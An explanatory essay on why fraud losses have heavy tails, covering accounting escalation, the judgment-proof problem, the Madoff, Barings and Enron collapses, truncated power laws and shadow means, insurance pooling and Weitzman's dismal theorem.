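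### Frauds that must grow to stay hidden

Some frauds grow because stopping would expose them. In an interview for Global Finance's *Forecasting Future Fraud*, Joanne Horton of Warwick Business School describes how this happens in accounting. Companies record some income before the cash arrives, and managers can use these entries, called accruals, to move profit from next year into this year. This lowers next year's profit by the same amount, so the managers then have to cover that gap as well as find whatever they need to beat the new forecast.

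For example, suppose a company earns $100 million a year but reports profits growing by 10% a year. In the first year it brings forward $10 million from the next year's profit. In the second year it has only $90 million left and must report $121 million, so it brings forward $31 million. It needs $64 million in the third year and $111 million in the fourth, which is more than a full year's true profit. The amount grows elevenfold in three years, doubling about every ten months, even though the managers become no greedier or more confident.

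This growth slows to about 27% a year by the tenth year. The need to cover earlier manipulation can therefore explain how a small misstatement becomes a large one, but by itself it would not sustain a very heavy tail indefinitely.

The process may begin before there is any fraud. CoBS Insights' *Predicting Fraud Before It Happens* (2026) describes managers who use up the legitimate flexibility in accounting rules before they begin to misrepresent results.

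*Cheating in science, sports, journalism, business, and art* (2023) observes that embezzlers often take more than is there and then have to replace missing funds indefinitely. It adds that business frauds leave a paper trail, which makes them hard to walk away from. Both points make it more plausible to assume that frauds continue until they are discovered.

Rogue traders like Leeson have a chance of escaping only if they take larger risks. Suppose a trader always bets an amount equal to his hidden losses, at even odds. Each bet either wipes out the loss or doubles it, so the share of losses that reach a given size halves each time that size doubles. This gives a tail index of 1. If he also has a 10% chance of being discovered before each bet, the tail index for discovered losses is about 1.15. A heavy tail can therefore arise even if the trader learns nothing about his supervisors.

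### Large companies and senior people

Fraud losses can also have a heavy tail without any fraud growing over time, because some companies are far larger than others. *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007) reports that Robert Axtell found a tail index of about 1 for US companies by number of employees, and 0.99 by receipts. If every fraud cost the same share of a company's receipts, losses in dollars would have an index of 0.99 too.

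*The Interrupted Power Law and the Size of Shadow Banking* (Fiaschi, Kondor et al., 2013) found that the assets of the world's largest companies follow a Pareto distribution only over an intermediate range. The distribution cuts off sharply at the top, where almost all the companies are financial. If fraud losses were proportional to assets, the largest losses would also be rarer than a simple power law predicts.

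A large company has more to lose, which makes a multibillion-dollar fraud possible, but the typical fraud there is no larger than at a small business. In ACFE's survey, organizations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, at $126,000, and no group's median was below $100,000.

How much someone can take depends on their position. Owners and executives took a median of $20,700 a month for 23 months, while ordinary employees took $6,300 a month for eight months. The median loss they caused was more than nine times as large because they took money about three times as fast for about three times as long. Groups of three or more people also caused much larger losses than people acting alone. Their frauds did not last any longer, but they took $27,000 a month, compared with $4,600 for one person.

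### Evidence that separates the causes

Company size could explain much of the tail in dollar amounts, but it cannot explain the index of 0.65 for restatements, because those are measured relative to assets.

Whether individual frauds grow is harder to establish. ACFE's median losses double with about every 12 to 15 months of duration. Putting that doubling time into the formula for α, with half of all frauds discovered within 12 months, would give an index between 1.0 and about 1.25, close to the 1.2 for internal fraud at UniCredit. But dividing each median by the midpoint of its duration band suggests a simpler explanation.

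| Duration | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 7–12 months | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | $250,000 | $8,000 |
| 37–48 months | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | $800,000 | $15,000 |

The loss per month hardly changes until the last band, as we would expect if a typical thief took a steady amount each month. If frauds doubled every eight months, the median in the last band would be nearly $4 million. Steady theft with a constant discovery rate gives an exponential distribution of losses, which has a thin tail. The heavy tail in this survey therefore probably comes mainly from differences between people and schemes, with escalation in only a minority of cases.

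These figures compare different frauds, though, so they could miss growth within each one. If the fastest-growing frauds are discovered early, those that last five years will be the slow-growing ones. Restatements are better evidence because they can show the misstatement in each year of the same fraud, and Cheynel and colleagues do find escalation in misstatement data. But the need to cover earlier manipulation is also strongest in accounting fraud, so escalation alone does not show that managers are learning.

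A change of auditor could help show whether a fraud grew because the manager became confident that the auditor was ineffective or because the manager had to cover earlier misstatements. A confident manager would know much less about the new auditor and would probably scale back, but one who was covering earlier misstatements could not do so without revealing the shortfall.

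## What bankruptcy and other mechanisms limit in a fraud

A growing fraud can also end because the company runs out of money. Bankruptcy usually stops the company from doing further damage, which limits the harm. Because a company can lose only what it has, bankruptcy also caps what the company and its owners pay for damage already done. Other people bear the rest, so this cap does not reduce the total harm.

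Four mechanisms can limit the harm itself:

- time: a scheme that needs cash collapses when the cash runs out
- reach: fraudsters can take only what the company holds or can borrow
- spread: other companies have separate books and staff, so a fraud at one does not continue at the next
- dependence: fraudsters need the company alive, because it gives them access to money and a cover for taking it

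The time limit is strictest for a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Suppose a scheme collects $100 million, leaves it in a bank account and reports gains of 12% a year, while nobody withdraws money and no new customers join. After six years the customers' statements add up to $197 million, and the scheme can survive unless customers ask for more than half of that. After 18 years they add up to $769 million, and requests for 13% of that would empty the account. New deposits postpone the collapse, but they also add to the balances that customers can demand.

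Accounting fraud has a weaker time limit. WorldCom's false entries used no cash, so they could continue as long as the company could pay its real bills. Small thefts from a large company have practically no such limit, because the company earns the money back faster than the thief takes it.

Fraudsters can take only the money they can reach, but the damage they cause can be much larger. A manufacturer that falsifies a safety test to save $1 million may cause injuries that cost $100 million. Even the money at stake can exceed what a company owns, because it can borrow or sign contracts it cannot afford to honor.

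Fraud does not easily spread from one company to another, because the second would need its own dishonest managers, and its own auditors and directors would have to miss what they were doing. The losses can still spread, since companies lend to each other and share suppliers.

Fraudsters who depend on a company have a reason not to take so much that it fails. That reason disappears when they expect the company to fail anyway. They then do best by taking everything they can, or by gambling with what is left, as rogue traders do.

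### How collapse thins the far tail

In the growth model described earlier, a fraud grows at a rate g until someone discovers it, which happens at a rate d, and the tail index α is d/g. Collapse is another way for a fraud to end. Suppose that the rate of collapse rises in proportion to the fraud's size, and let K be the size at which collapse is as likely as discovery. Frauds of size x then end at a rate of d(1 + x/K), and the chance that the final size exceeds x is

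P(X > x) = (L / x)^α e^(−α(x − L)/K).

This is the original power law multiplied by an exponential factor. The factor is close to 1 when x is far below K, and it falls very quickly above K. The table uses a starting size of $1 million, an index of 0.65 and a K of $10 billion.

| Final size | Discovery only | Discovery and collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 1 in 90 | 1 in 95 |
| Above $10 billion | 1 in 400 | 1 in 760 |
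| Above $100 billion | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1.2 million |

Data on frauds below $1 billion would hardly distinguish between these two columns, even though they differ by a factor of more than 600 at $100 billion.

The result depends on the risk of collapse continuing to rise. If that risk stopped rising once it equaled the risk of discovery, the far tail would still be a power law, with an index of 1.3 instead of 0.65.

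K differs between companies, since a loss of $10 million could bankrupt a small company but would barely affect a giant one. If K is proportional to company size, and company sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1, then the losses of all companies together also follow a power law. Its index is 1.65 if frauds start at the same dollar size everywhere, and about 1 if they start at a fixed share of the company's size. The steep exponential drop caused by collapse appears only at losses too large for even the biggest companies to survive.

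### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and $600 million in debts, which leaves $400 million for its shareholders. Its managers commit a fraud that costs outsiders $5 billion and brings the company nothing. If a court orders the company to compensate the victims in full, it owes $5.6 billion in total. If all claims rank equally, lenders and victims each receive about 18 cents on the dollar.

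| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | $400 million |
| Lenders | $493 million |
| Victims of the fraud | $4,107 million |
| Total | $5,000 million |

Bankruptcy law determines how the $5 billion loss is divided but can't reduce it. The loss usually grows, because lawyers and administrators charge fees and a hurried sale of the company brings a low price.

Limited liability can increase harm by weakening a company's reasons to prevent it. Shavell (1986) analyzed this effect for accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment proof if it cannot pay everything it legally owes. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000.

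The same reasoning applies to a firm with $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million. But the firm can pay at most $1 billion, so it expects to pay only $10 million.

In Shavell's model, the firm can reduce the chance of an accident by taking more care. If care costs x, the chance of an accident is p(x) and the harm is H, then the best level of care for society minimizes

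x + p(x)H.

A firm that is liable for every accident it causes, has assets A below H and cares only about its average cost will instead minimize

x + p(x)A.

Suppose the chance of an accident starts at 1% and halves with every $10 million spent on care. Society would then be best off if the firm spent about $51 million, which would lower the chance to roughly 1 in 3,500. But the firm will spend nothing, because the first $10 million would reduce its expected payment by only $5 million. It would spend money on care only if its assets exceeded about $1.4 billion.

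A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it was careless, gives a stronger incentive because spending the $51 million eliminates the firm's liability instead of just making it less likely. In this example, a firm with more than about $18 billion in assets would take full care, even though the possible harm is $50 billion. The firm with $1 billion still would not, since it would spend $51 million to avoid an expected payment of $10 million.

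Shavell considers several remedies, each with a drawback. Compulsory insurance makes firms pay for the risk through their premiums, but it can make them less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions. A minimum asset requirement excludes firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell (2005) also discusses this drawback in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Lawmakers can extend liability to others who have some control over the firm, such as a parent company, or regulate safety directly. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes extending an AI developer's liability to its competitors.

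Unlike accidents, fraud is deliberate, and the managers who commit it may gain personally. Insurance is less useful against fraud because directors' and officers' policies do not cover convicted executives. Criminal punishment matters more because a prison sentence does not depend on what the company can pay. Shavell includes criminal punishment among his remedies but notes that it is costly for society to impose.

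### Madoff: withdrawals end a Ponzi scheme

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from his brokerage firm in New York. He told customers he was trading shares and options, but kept their money in a bank account. His staff used past share prices to invent trades that would have earned 10% to 17% a year. The firm's auditor had three employees, one of them semi-retired, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court, S.D. New York, in *Securities Investor Protection Corp. v. Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* (2010).

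Madoff admitted that the scheme had been running since at least the early 1990s, so it lasted for more than 15 years. If half of all remaining frauds came to light every year, only about 1 in 33,000 would last that long. Discovery had largely failed as a limit, and it was withdrawals that ended the scheme. GAO's *Securities Investor Protection Corporation* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the yearly flows:

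| Year | Deposits | Withdrawals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $4.5 billion | $5.7 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 2007 | $9.4 billion | $6.4 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| 2008 | $8.5 billion | $12.6 billion | −$4.1 billion |

The scheme survived a net outflow in 2005, and deposits more than doubled within the next two years. It collapsed in 2008, when withdrawals were almost twice as high as the year before. GAO notes that some customers may have suspected something was wrong, but many were probably reacting to the financial crisis. The time limit therefore took effect only when an outside shock led customers to withdraw their money. Without the crisis, the scheme might have grown for several more years.

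The size of the loss depends on what we count. On the last statements, accounts with positive balances added up to $73.1 billion. Subtracting $8.3 billion for accounts with negative balances gives the more familiar figure of $64.8 billion, most of which was invented profit. The customers who filed claims had lost $17.3 billion of their own money, about 27% of the $64.8 billion.

Even the loss of principal was mostly a transfer between customers. GAO's totals cover nearly all accounts, including those whose holders never filed a claim. Customers who had paid in more than they withdrew lost a total of $19.9 billion, of which $17.7 billion went to customers who had withdrawn more than they paid in. Madoff and his firm had spent or still held the remaining $2.2 billion or so. The scheme could show $64.8 billion on its statements with very little money of its own because it passed most of each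 new deposit on to earlier investors.

Madoff's customers used statements showing invented profits to plan their finances and pay taxes, as the Second Circuit's *In re Bernard L. Madoff* (2011) observed. The court still agreed that claims should depend on the cash customers had paid in and taken out. Paying claims for fictitious profits would have left less for people who had lost real money.

Madoff's firm had little to repay them with. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee liquidating the firm, had recovered $1.09 billion by June 2009. The only part of the business he could sell, which traded shares with other institutions, brought at most $25.5 million, according to *Trustee's First Interim Report*. He raised far more by suing people who had received money from the scheme. One settlement, covering the accounts of the investor Jeffry Picower, returned $7.2 billion. Bankruptcy law let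 Picard reclaim fictitious profits that customers had withdrawn in the two years before the collapse, and also principal from those who should have known about the fraud. He tried to use New York law to go back six years, but in 2014 an appeals court blocked those claims against ordinary customers.

By July 24, 2026, the trustee had recovered $15.48 billion, according to his website, the Madoff Recovery Initiative (2026). Its *Statements & Press Releases* (2026) reports that customers with accepted claims have received about 73% of what they are owed, plus advances of up to $500,000 each. These recoveries distribute the loss more fairly, but much of the money came from other customers, who had to return profits they had believed were real.

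People who had no account with Madoff also lost money. About two thirds of the 16,519 claims came from people who had invested through other funds, and the trustee rejected these claims because the claimants were not direct customers. *A Message from the SIPA Trustee's Chief Counsel, David J. Sheehan* (2017) estimates that such "feeder funds" accounted for about 69% of the losses. The funds' separate books and staff did not protect their investors, because the money was with Madoff.

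### Barings: a loss larger than the bank's capital

The collapse of Barings shows that a fraud can reach well beyond a company's own money. Nick Leeson traded contracts on Japanese shares and bonds from Singapore, where he also controlled the record-keeping and could hide his losses. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated the collapse and published figures showing how large the hidden loss was at different dates.

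| Date | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1992 | £2 million |
| End of 1993 | £23 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million |
| February 27, 1995 | £827 million |

The loss grew roughly tenfold in each of 1993 and 1994, then fourfold in the last eight weeks. By the end it exceeded Barings' capital. Leeson could lose this much because his contracts required only a small upfront payment, followed by more cash as the market moved against him. Head office in London kept sending that cash, believing most of it was for clients' trades.

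The need for cash eventually stopped Leeson, but only after the bank was insolvent. This kind of time limit takes effect only when money runs out, and a bank with good credit can keep raising money for longer than it should. The dependence limit didn't restrain Leeson either, because a rogue trader can escape his losses only by betting more.

British banks discussed a joint rescue over the final weekend. They would have had to take on Leeson's open contracts, whose cost depended on how Japanese share prices moved next, and nobody would accept an unlimited loss. The Bank of England refused to use public money, and Barings failed. The Dutch bank ING bought it for £1 a few days later and took on most of its obligations, including those to depositors. The shareholders lost their investment. ING did not take on the parent company's subordinated bonds, whose holders had agreed to be repaid after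 other lenders.

The shareholders could lose no more than their stake, so others had to bear the rest of the loss. ING paid for much of it by putting new money into the bank. Customers were almost unharmed because a solvent competitor thought the business was worth saving.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen: harm to other firms

Enron, an energy company in Houston, used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and inflate profits. In November 2001 it reduced its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $586 million. The stock market had valued the company at about $70 billion at its peak in 2000, more than a hundred times the correction. Investors had based much of that valuation on a false picture of the business, and the shares had already fallen far before the correction.

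Enron depended on the confidence of its lenders and trading partners, which it lost within weeks. Rating agencies cut its debt to junk status, a planned merger with a rival failed, and the company filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. The bankruptcy ended the fraud, but too late to protect employees. About 4,000 of them lost their jobs within days, and many also lost their savings, because more than half of the money in the company's retirement plan had been in Enron shares.

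Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice for destroying documents about Enron, and a jury convicted it in June. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, had long since lost its clients and stopped auditing.

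Andersen had separate books and staff, so in that respect the spread limit was in place. But an auditor's main asset is its reputation, and Andersen could not separate its Houston office's reputation from the rest of the firm's. The other large accounting firms took over most of its clients and hired many of its people. This prevented a general shortage of auditors, but the partners still lost their investment in the firm, and some employees lost their jobs.

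Enron's shareholders also sued others for the money that Enron could not pay. They recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks that had helped finance Enron's transactions. As in the Madoff case, the law shifted some of the loss to parties outside the company that committed the fraud, but did not reduce the total harm.

The effect on market confidence is harder to estimate. Suspicion spread from Andersen's other clients to company accounts in general. After WorldCom's fraud also came to light, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for auditors and company accounts. Complying with it cost US companies an estimated $19.9 billion a year. We can't count all of this as harm from Enron, since other frauds contributed to the law and better accounts have benefits. Still, the estimate suggests that the indirect costs of a famous fraud can be many times the original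 misstatement.

### Can a fraud harm the whole market?

Enron is a reason to doubt that separate companies contain the damage from a fraud. If a large enough fraud makes people distrust all banks or all company accounts, they may withdraw money from honest firms too. Even a solvent bank can fail this way if it has lent out most of its deposits. The total harm then depends on how people react and is hard to estimate from the fraudulent company's assets.

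When a company fails, other institutions absorb much of the shock. A central bank can lend to solvent banks that are temporarily short of cash. When Barings failed, the Bank of England announced that it was ready to supply cash to the banking system, and no general panic followed. Deposit insurance gives ordinary customers less reason to join a run. Solvent competitors can take over useful parts of the failed company, as ING did with Barings and other auditors did with Andersen's clients.

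This reply is convincing for a single fraud in a healthy financial system, but these institutions have limited capacity. When Madoff's fraud collapsed, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed US brokers, had a fund with a target size of $1 billion, compared with $17.3 billion in lost principal. It could borrow up to another $1 billion from the Treasury, a limit that Congress raised to $2.5 billion in 2010. SIPC could help because it covers at most $500,000 per customer and the trustee recovered so much from other sources. It has advanced about $851 million to Madoff's customers and also pays the trustee's costs, including nearly $38 million in fees for one four-month period in 2025.

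Honest brokers pay for much of this through SIPC, which replaced its flat charge of $150 a year per member with 0.25% of each member's net operating revenue. The new charge averaged $91,755 per firm in 2010 and raised about $400 million a year in total. This spread the loss so thinly that no broker was likely to fail because of it. It would work much less well if a shared cause made many brokers fail at once, because fewer firms would be left to pay.

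Government guarantees can also give a fraud more time before it collapses. In the 1980s, depositors kept putting money into American savings institutions that were already insolvent, because the government insured their deposits. Some managers used the extra time to make risky investments or steal. The cleanup cost taxpayers more than $100 billion, although high interest rates and bad loans caused more of the losses than fraud did. Deposit insurance prevents panics, but it also prevents the withdrawals that would force a dishonest bank to close, so a supervisor has to be willing to close it.

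### The limits that rely on outsiders

All four limits depend on people or institutions outside the company, but the limit on time depends on them least. A scheme that has promised more cash than it holds will fail even if no regulator looks at it, as long as customers can demand their money and have somewhere else to put it. Both were true of Madoff's customers, and their withdrawals ended a fraud that his auditor and regulators had missed. The customers were not trying to check on him, though, which helps explain why the withdrawals came so late.

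Lenders and trading partners limit a company's reach by refusing to provide more money or by demanding security. If they trust the company too much, as Barings' head office trusted Leeson, its reach can grow far beyond its own capital. They also have to refuse early, because a lender who stops only when the company is insolvent prevents further losses but can't undo earlier ones.

How far a fraud's losses spread depends partly on the law, which treats companies as separate and lets a company's creditors claim only that company's assets. It also depends on institutions that keep payments moving between the surviving firms. The day after Madoff's arrest on December 11, 2008, two clearing houses, which settle trades between financial firms, stopped acting for his firm. Financial institutions that had lent it securities bought replacements and calculated how much of its collateral they had to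 return. The clearing houses finished settling the firm's legitimate trades by about the end of January. Without them, firms that had nothing to do with the Ponzi scheme could have lost money on unfinished trades.

Dependence relies most heavily on courts and police. A company's failure stops its managers only if they cannot open another company and continue. In Madoff's case, the FBI arrested him, a court froze his assets within a week, and a judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison. If he had been free to keep the remaining cash and recruit new customers under another name, the fraud could have continued after the firm failed.

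## What a ceiling does to a heavy-tailed loss

A fraud's cost has a ceiling even if the fraud is never discovered and never collapses, so the true average must be finite. Chen and Wang still defend infinite-mean models because these models often fit the data better. They can fit well because a ceiling has no visible effect on the data until losses come close to it.

In the St. Petersburg paradox, a gambling puzzle, a ceiling on the prize makes an infinite mean finite. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the casino can pay at most about $1 billion, the expected winnings are only $31. Raising that ceiling more than a hundred-thousandfold, to $141 trillion,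 adds only $17, for a total of $48.

The prizes in this game have a tail index of 1. When the index is lower, the mean depends much more on the ceiling.

### The mean of a power law with a ceiling

If losses follow a power law between a threshold L and a ceiling H, and never exceed H, the chance that a loss X is larger than x is

P(X > x) = [(L/x)^α − (L/H)^α] / [1 − (L/H)^α].

Statisticians call this a truncated power law. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, give a formula for its mean, which we can rearrange as

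mean = L × α/(1 − α) × [(H/L)^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − (L/H)^α].

This holds for any α except 1, where the mean is L ln(H/L) / (1 − L/H). The table uses a threshold of $1 million. Its lowest index, 0.65, is the estimate for accounting fraud relative to company size.

| Ceiling H | α = 0.65 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $19 million | $6.9 million | $4.5 million | $2.9 million |
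| $100 billion | $103 million | $11.5 million | $5.4 million | $3.0 million |
| $100 trillion | $1.17 billion | $18.4 million | $5.8 million | $3.0 million |
| None | infinite | infinite | $6 million | $3 million |

With an index of 1.5, the mean loss stays near $3 million under all three ceilings. With an index of 0.65, the mean is about 60 times as large under the highest ceiling as under the lowest, but the median is about $2.9 million under all three, so the size of a typical loss can't be used to infer which ceiling applies.

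The bands used earlier to explain infinite means also explain this result. Each band covers losses twice as large as the band below. When α is 0.65, each band adds about 27% more to the mean than the previous one, up to the ceiling. The top band, from half the ceiling to the ceiling, contributes more than a fifth of the mean. So when α is below 1, the expected loss depends mainly on the largest possible loss.

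There is more than one way to impose a ceiling, and the choice affects the result. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, describe three. An analyst can cut the distribution off, as above, so that larger losses never happen. She can cap it, so that larger events still happen but count as a loss of exactly H. Or she can compress the largest losses gradually so that they approach H without reaching it. With an index of 0.65, the means are:

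| Ceiling H | Cut off | Compressed gradually | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $19 million | $27 million | $30 million |
| $100 billion | $103 million | $141 million | $159 million |
| $100 trillion | $1.17 billion | $1.60 billion | $1.80 billion |

Chen and colleagues warn that the results of such corrections can vary widely with the method. Here the choice of method changes the mean by a factor of about 1.5, much less than the ceiling does.

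The capped version also gives the expected payment of a judgment-proof company. A company with $1 billion in assets would expect to pay about $30 million per event, even if the harm averaged $1.17 billion and could reach $100 trillion. Capping the harm at the company's assets would therefore understate the risk by a factor of about 40.

### What a record without large losses proves

The highest ceiling in the table, $100 trillion, is a little less than the world economy produces in a year. No fraud has come anywhere near this size, and the company would normally collapse, ending the fraud, long before losses grew that large. The table includes this ceiling to show what follows if the power law continues that far.

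With an index of 0.65, about 1 event in 1,800 causes a loss above $100 billion, and these events account for about 91% of the expected loss. A record of 1,000 independent events has a 57% chance of containing none of them. Across records with no such event, the average loss would be about $103 million per event, compared with a true mean of $1.17 billion.

That $103 million is also the mean under a ceiling of $100 billion, because a record without any loss above $100 billion looks exactly like one from a world in which such losses are impossible. The only evidence for the lower ceiling is the absence of larger losses, which we can weigh using Bayes' rule. Suppose the analyst initially thinks the two ceilings are equally likely. Seeing no loss above $100 billion in a thousand events was certain under the lower ceiling and had a 57% chance under the higher one, so the probability of the higher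 ceiling falls from 50% to 36%. Her estimate of the mean falls by less than a quarter, from about $636 million to about $491 million.

It would take about 5,400 events to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss above $100 billion. Even that assumes the events are independent and the risk stays the same. If the worst losses come from a cause that has only recently become possible, older events provide little evidence about them.

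The calculation depends heavily on the index. With an index of 1.5, only about 1 event in 32 million would exceed $100 billion, and those events would account for about 0.3% of the expected loss. We could then use the same clean record to estimate the average loss well, though it would be poor evidence about whether a loss above $100 billion can happen. A clean record is therefore reassuring about the expected loss only if we have other reasons to think the tail is thin or the ceiling is low.

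### Recovering a finite mean

Cirillo and Taleb developed their method for losses that appear to have an infinite mean but cannot exceed a known ceiling. Their main example is a bank's operational losses. A $10 billion loss ruins a bank worth $10 billion, and a $15 billion loss would be no worse for the bank itself. An unbounded power law fitted to the bank's past losses does not include this limit.

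The method starts by stretching the losses so that the ceiling moves out to infinity. Each loss Y becomes

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)].

Losses far below the ceiling hardly change. If the ceiling is $100 billion and L is negligible, a loss of $1 billion becomes $1.005 billion, a loss of $50 billion becomes $69 billion, and a loss of $99 billion becomes $461 billion. Since the stretched losses have no upper limit, the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto curve to the largest of them. She then reverses the transformation to bring the fitted curve back below the ceiling, and calculates the mean of the result. Cirillo and Taleb call this the "shadow" mean because it is not visible in the data. The shadow mean corresponds to the gradual compression in the earlier table.

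To test the method, Cirillo and Taleb drew 1,000 values from a truncated power law with an index of 0.8, a threshold of 100 and a ceiling of 100 million. The true mean was about 5,940. The sample mean was only 3,516, while the shadow mean was 5,922. The close match is partly luck, because their estimate of the index, 0.82, was slightly too high. With the true index, the formula gives about 6,900, because it is based on gradual compression and the data had a sharp cutoff. That 16% error is still much smaller than the sample mean's error of about 40%.

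They then applied the method to Moscadelli's published estimates for banks, with an assumed ceiling of 100 billion. For the trading and sales business, the average of the worst 1% of losses was almost nine times their median. Moscadelli had reported the median because, without a ceiling, the average was infinite. Halving the ceiling to 50 billion reduced the corresponding average for corporate finance by 13%. For asset management, whose index of about 1.18 implies a finite mean, lowering the ceiling from 100 billion to 10 billion reduced the average by only 8%.

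Other researchers have estimated shadow means for deaths instead of money. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) estimates a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for pandemics that killed more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds that the shadow mean for wars is almost three times the recorded average when the threshold is low. In both cases, the historical average is probably too low because the worst possible events have not happened.

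The method requires the analyst to know the ceiling, H, which cannot be found from the data. In Cirillo and Taleb's test, a graph of the 1,000 values looked like an ordinary power law and did not show where the ceiling was. They report that changing H does not affect their conclusions as long as its order of magnitude stays the same. That order of magnitude is easy to find for a bank, because the bank's value is public, and the world's population sets a limit for wars. It is much harder to find for harm from AI, and nobody has established it.

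The choice of ceiling also determines whose loss the mean describes. Cirillo and Taleb say that their calculation covers only the bank's own losses, not any that spread through the financial system. A regulator estimating the expected harm to everyone would need a higher ceiling and probably a different tail index.

### Why pooling can make ruin more likely

Insurance normally works by pooling: many people who face independent risks share their losses, which makes each person's share more predictable. When losses have an infinite mean, pooling can make each share less predictable.

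Suppose two insurers each have $100 million in reserves and one policy. The losses on the two policies are independent, and each follows a power law with a minimum of $1 million and an index of 0.65. If each insurer keeps its own policy, it fails when its loss exceeds $100 million, which has a probability of 5.0%. If they split both losses equally, they fail together when the total exceeds $200 million, which has a probability of 6.5%. With an index of 1.5, pooling would instead reduce each insurer's chance of failure from 0.10% to about 0.07%.

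When two insurers pool their policies, each is exposed to twice as many losses, but a single loss has to be twice as large to ruin it. In a power law with index α, doubling the size of a loss divides the probability of one at least that large by 2^α. Pooling therefore lowers each insurer's chance of ruin when α is above 1 and raises it when α is below 1. For very large losses, sharing among n insurers multiplies each one's chance of ruin by about n^(1−α), which is 2.2 for ten insurers when α is 0.65.

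Pooling also means that if one insurer fails, the other does too. This raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 6.5%. The chance that at least one fails drops from 9.8% to 6.5%, but if they do fail, no solvent insurer is left to take over the business.

Chen and colleagues prove that when independent losses follow the same power law with an infinite mean, a portfolio spread across several of them is more likely to exceed any given amount above the minimum than a single loss with the same total exposure. An insurer that wants to avoid ruin should therefore hold one such risk instead of a mix. In their market model, insurers do not share these losses with each other, although they may gain by passing them to outsiders who can tolerate more risk. Chen and Wang add that the rule reverses for gains. If profits have an infinite mean, as those from some inventions may, an investor does better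 by spreading money over many such investments.

Chen and colleagues show that the penalty for pooling remains when losses are capped, provided the cap is high enough. In the example, any cap of at least $200 million leaves the pool's chance of failure at 6.5%, because a single loss can still use up both insurers' reserves. A lower cap can make pooling safer. If each policy pays at most $150 million, the pool can fail only if both losses exceed $50 million. The probability of that is about 0.6%, so pooling reduces the chance of failure from 5.0% to no more than that.

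This is why insurers limit their coverage, which leaves everything above $150 million to the policyholder or the victims.

Coverage limits also offer less protection when losses are not independent. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can sell many capped contracts on the same source of risk. Each new contract raises the most it could owe. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many losses arising from one shared cause. If one cause triggers 1,000 policies with a limit of $150 million each, the insurer could owe $150 billion.

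### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the cost of catastrophe

A cost-benefit analysis of a precaution compares its cost with the expected harm it prevents. When the harm has a thin tail, an analyst can ignore outcomes below some very low probability, because including them would barely change the answer. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) argues that this shortcut fails for catastrophes such as extreme climate change, and shows that the worst outcomes can dominate the analysis even when they are very unlikely and far in the future.

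Weitzman's argument starts from how little we can learn about events that have never happened. We cannot determine from past data exactly how strongly temperatures respond to greenhouse gases, so we have to average over many possible values. This averaging fattens the tail, much as combining policyholders with different average losses turned exponential curves into a power law. As a rough illustration, he assumed a 5% chance that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He derived these figures from 22 studies and an allowance for gases released by warming soils, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

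People can lose no more than 100% of what they consume, but this ceiling does not necessarily limit the expected harm. Economists usually assume that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, and in the standard formula the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Combined with a fat tail, this can make the expected harm infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

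To avoid recommending infinite spending, Weitzman limited how much society would give up to prevent the end of civilization. This limit is similar to the value that governments place on preventing one death. He argued that the limit is presumably very large and that the result depends critically on it.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but disputed how often the theorem applies. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that its conditions are limited and exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. A later draft sets these conditions out with a simple model. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, assumes that the value people get from consumption c is

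U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η), with η above 1.

Here η (eta) measures how sharply the harm rises as consumption falls. He also assumes that 1/c has a power-law tail. If its index is a, the harm from low consumption also follows a power law, with an index of

a / (η − 1).

The expected harm is infinite when the index for harm is 1 or less. In one of Nordhaus's examples, a is 2.5 and η is 2.5, so the index is about 1.7 and the expected harm is finite. In another, a is 2 and η is 3.5, so the index is 0.8 and the expected harm is infinite. A fat tail therefore makes the expected harm infinite only if it is fat enough relative to how quickly the harm grows.

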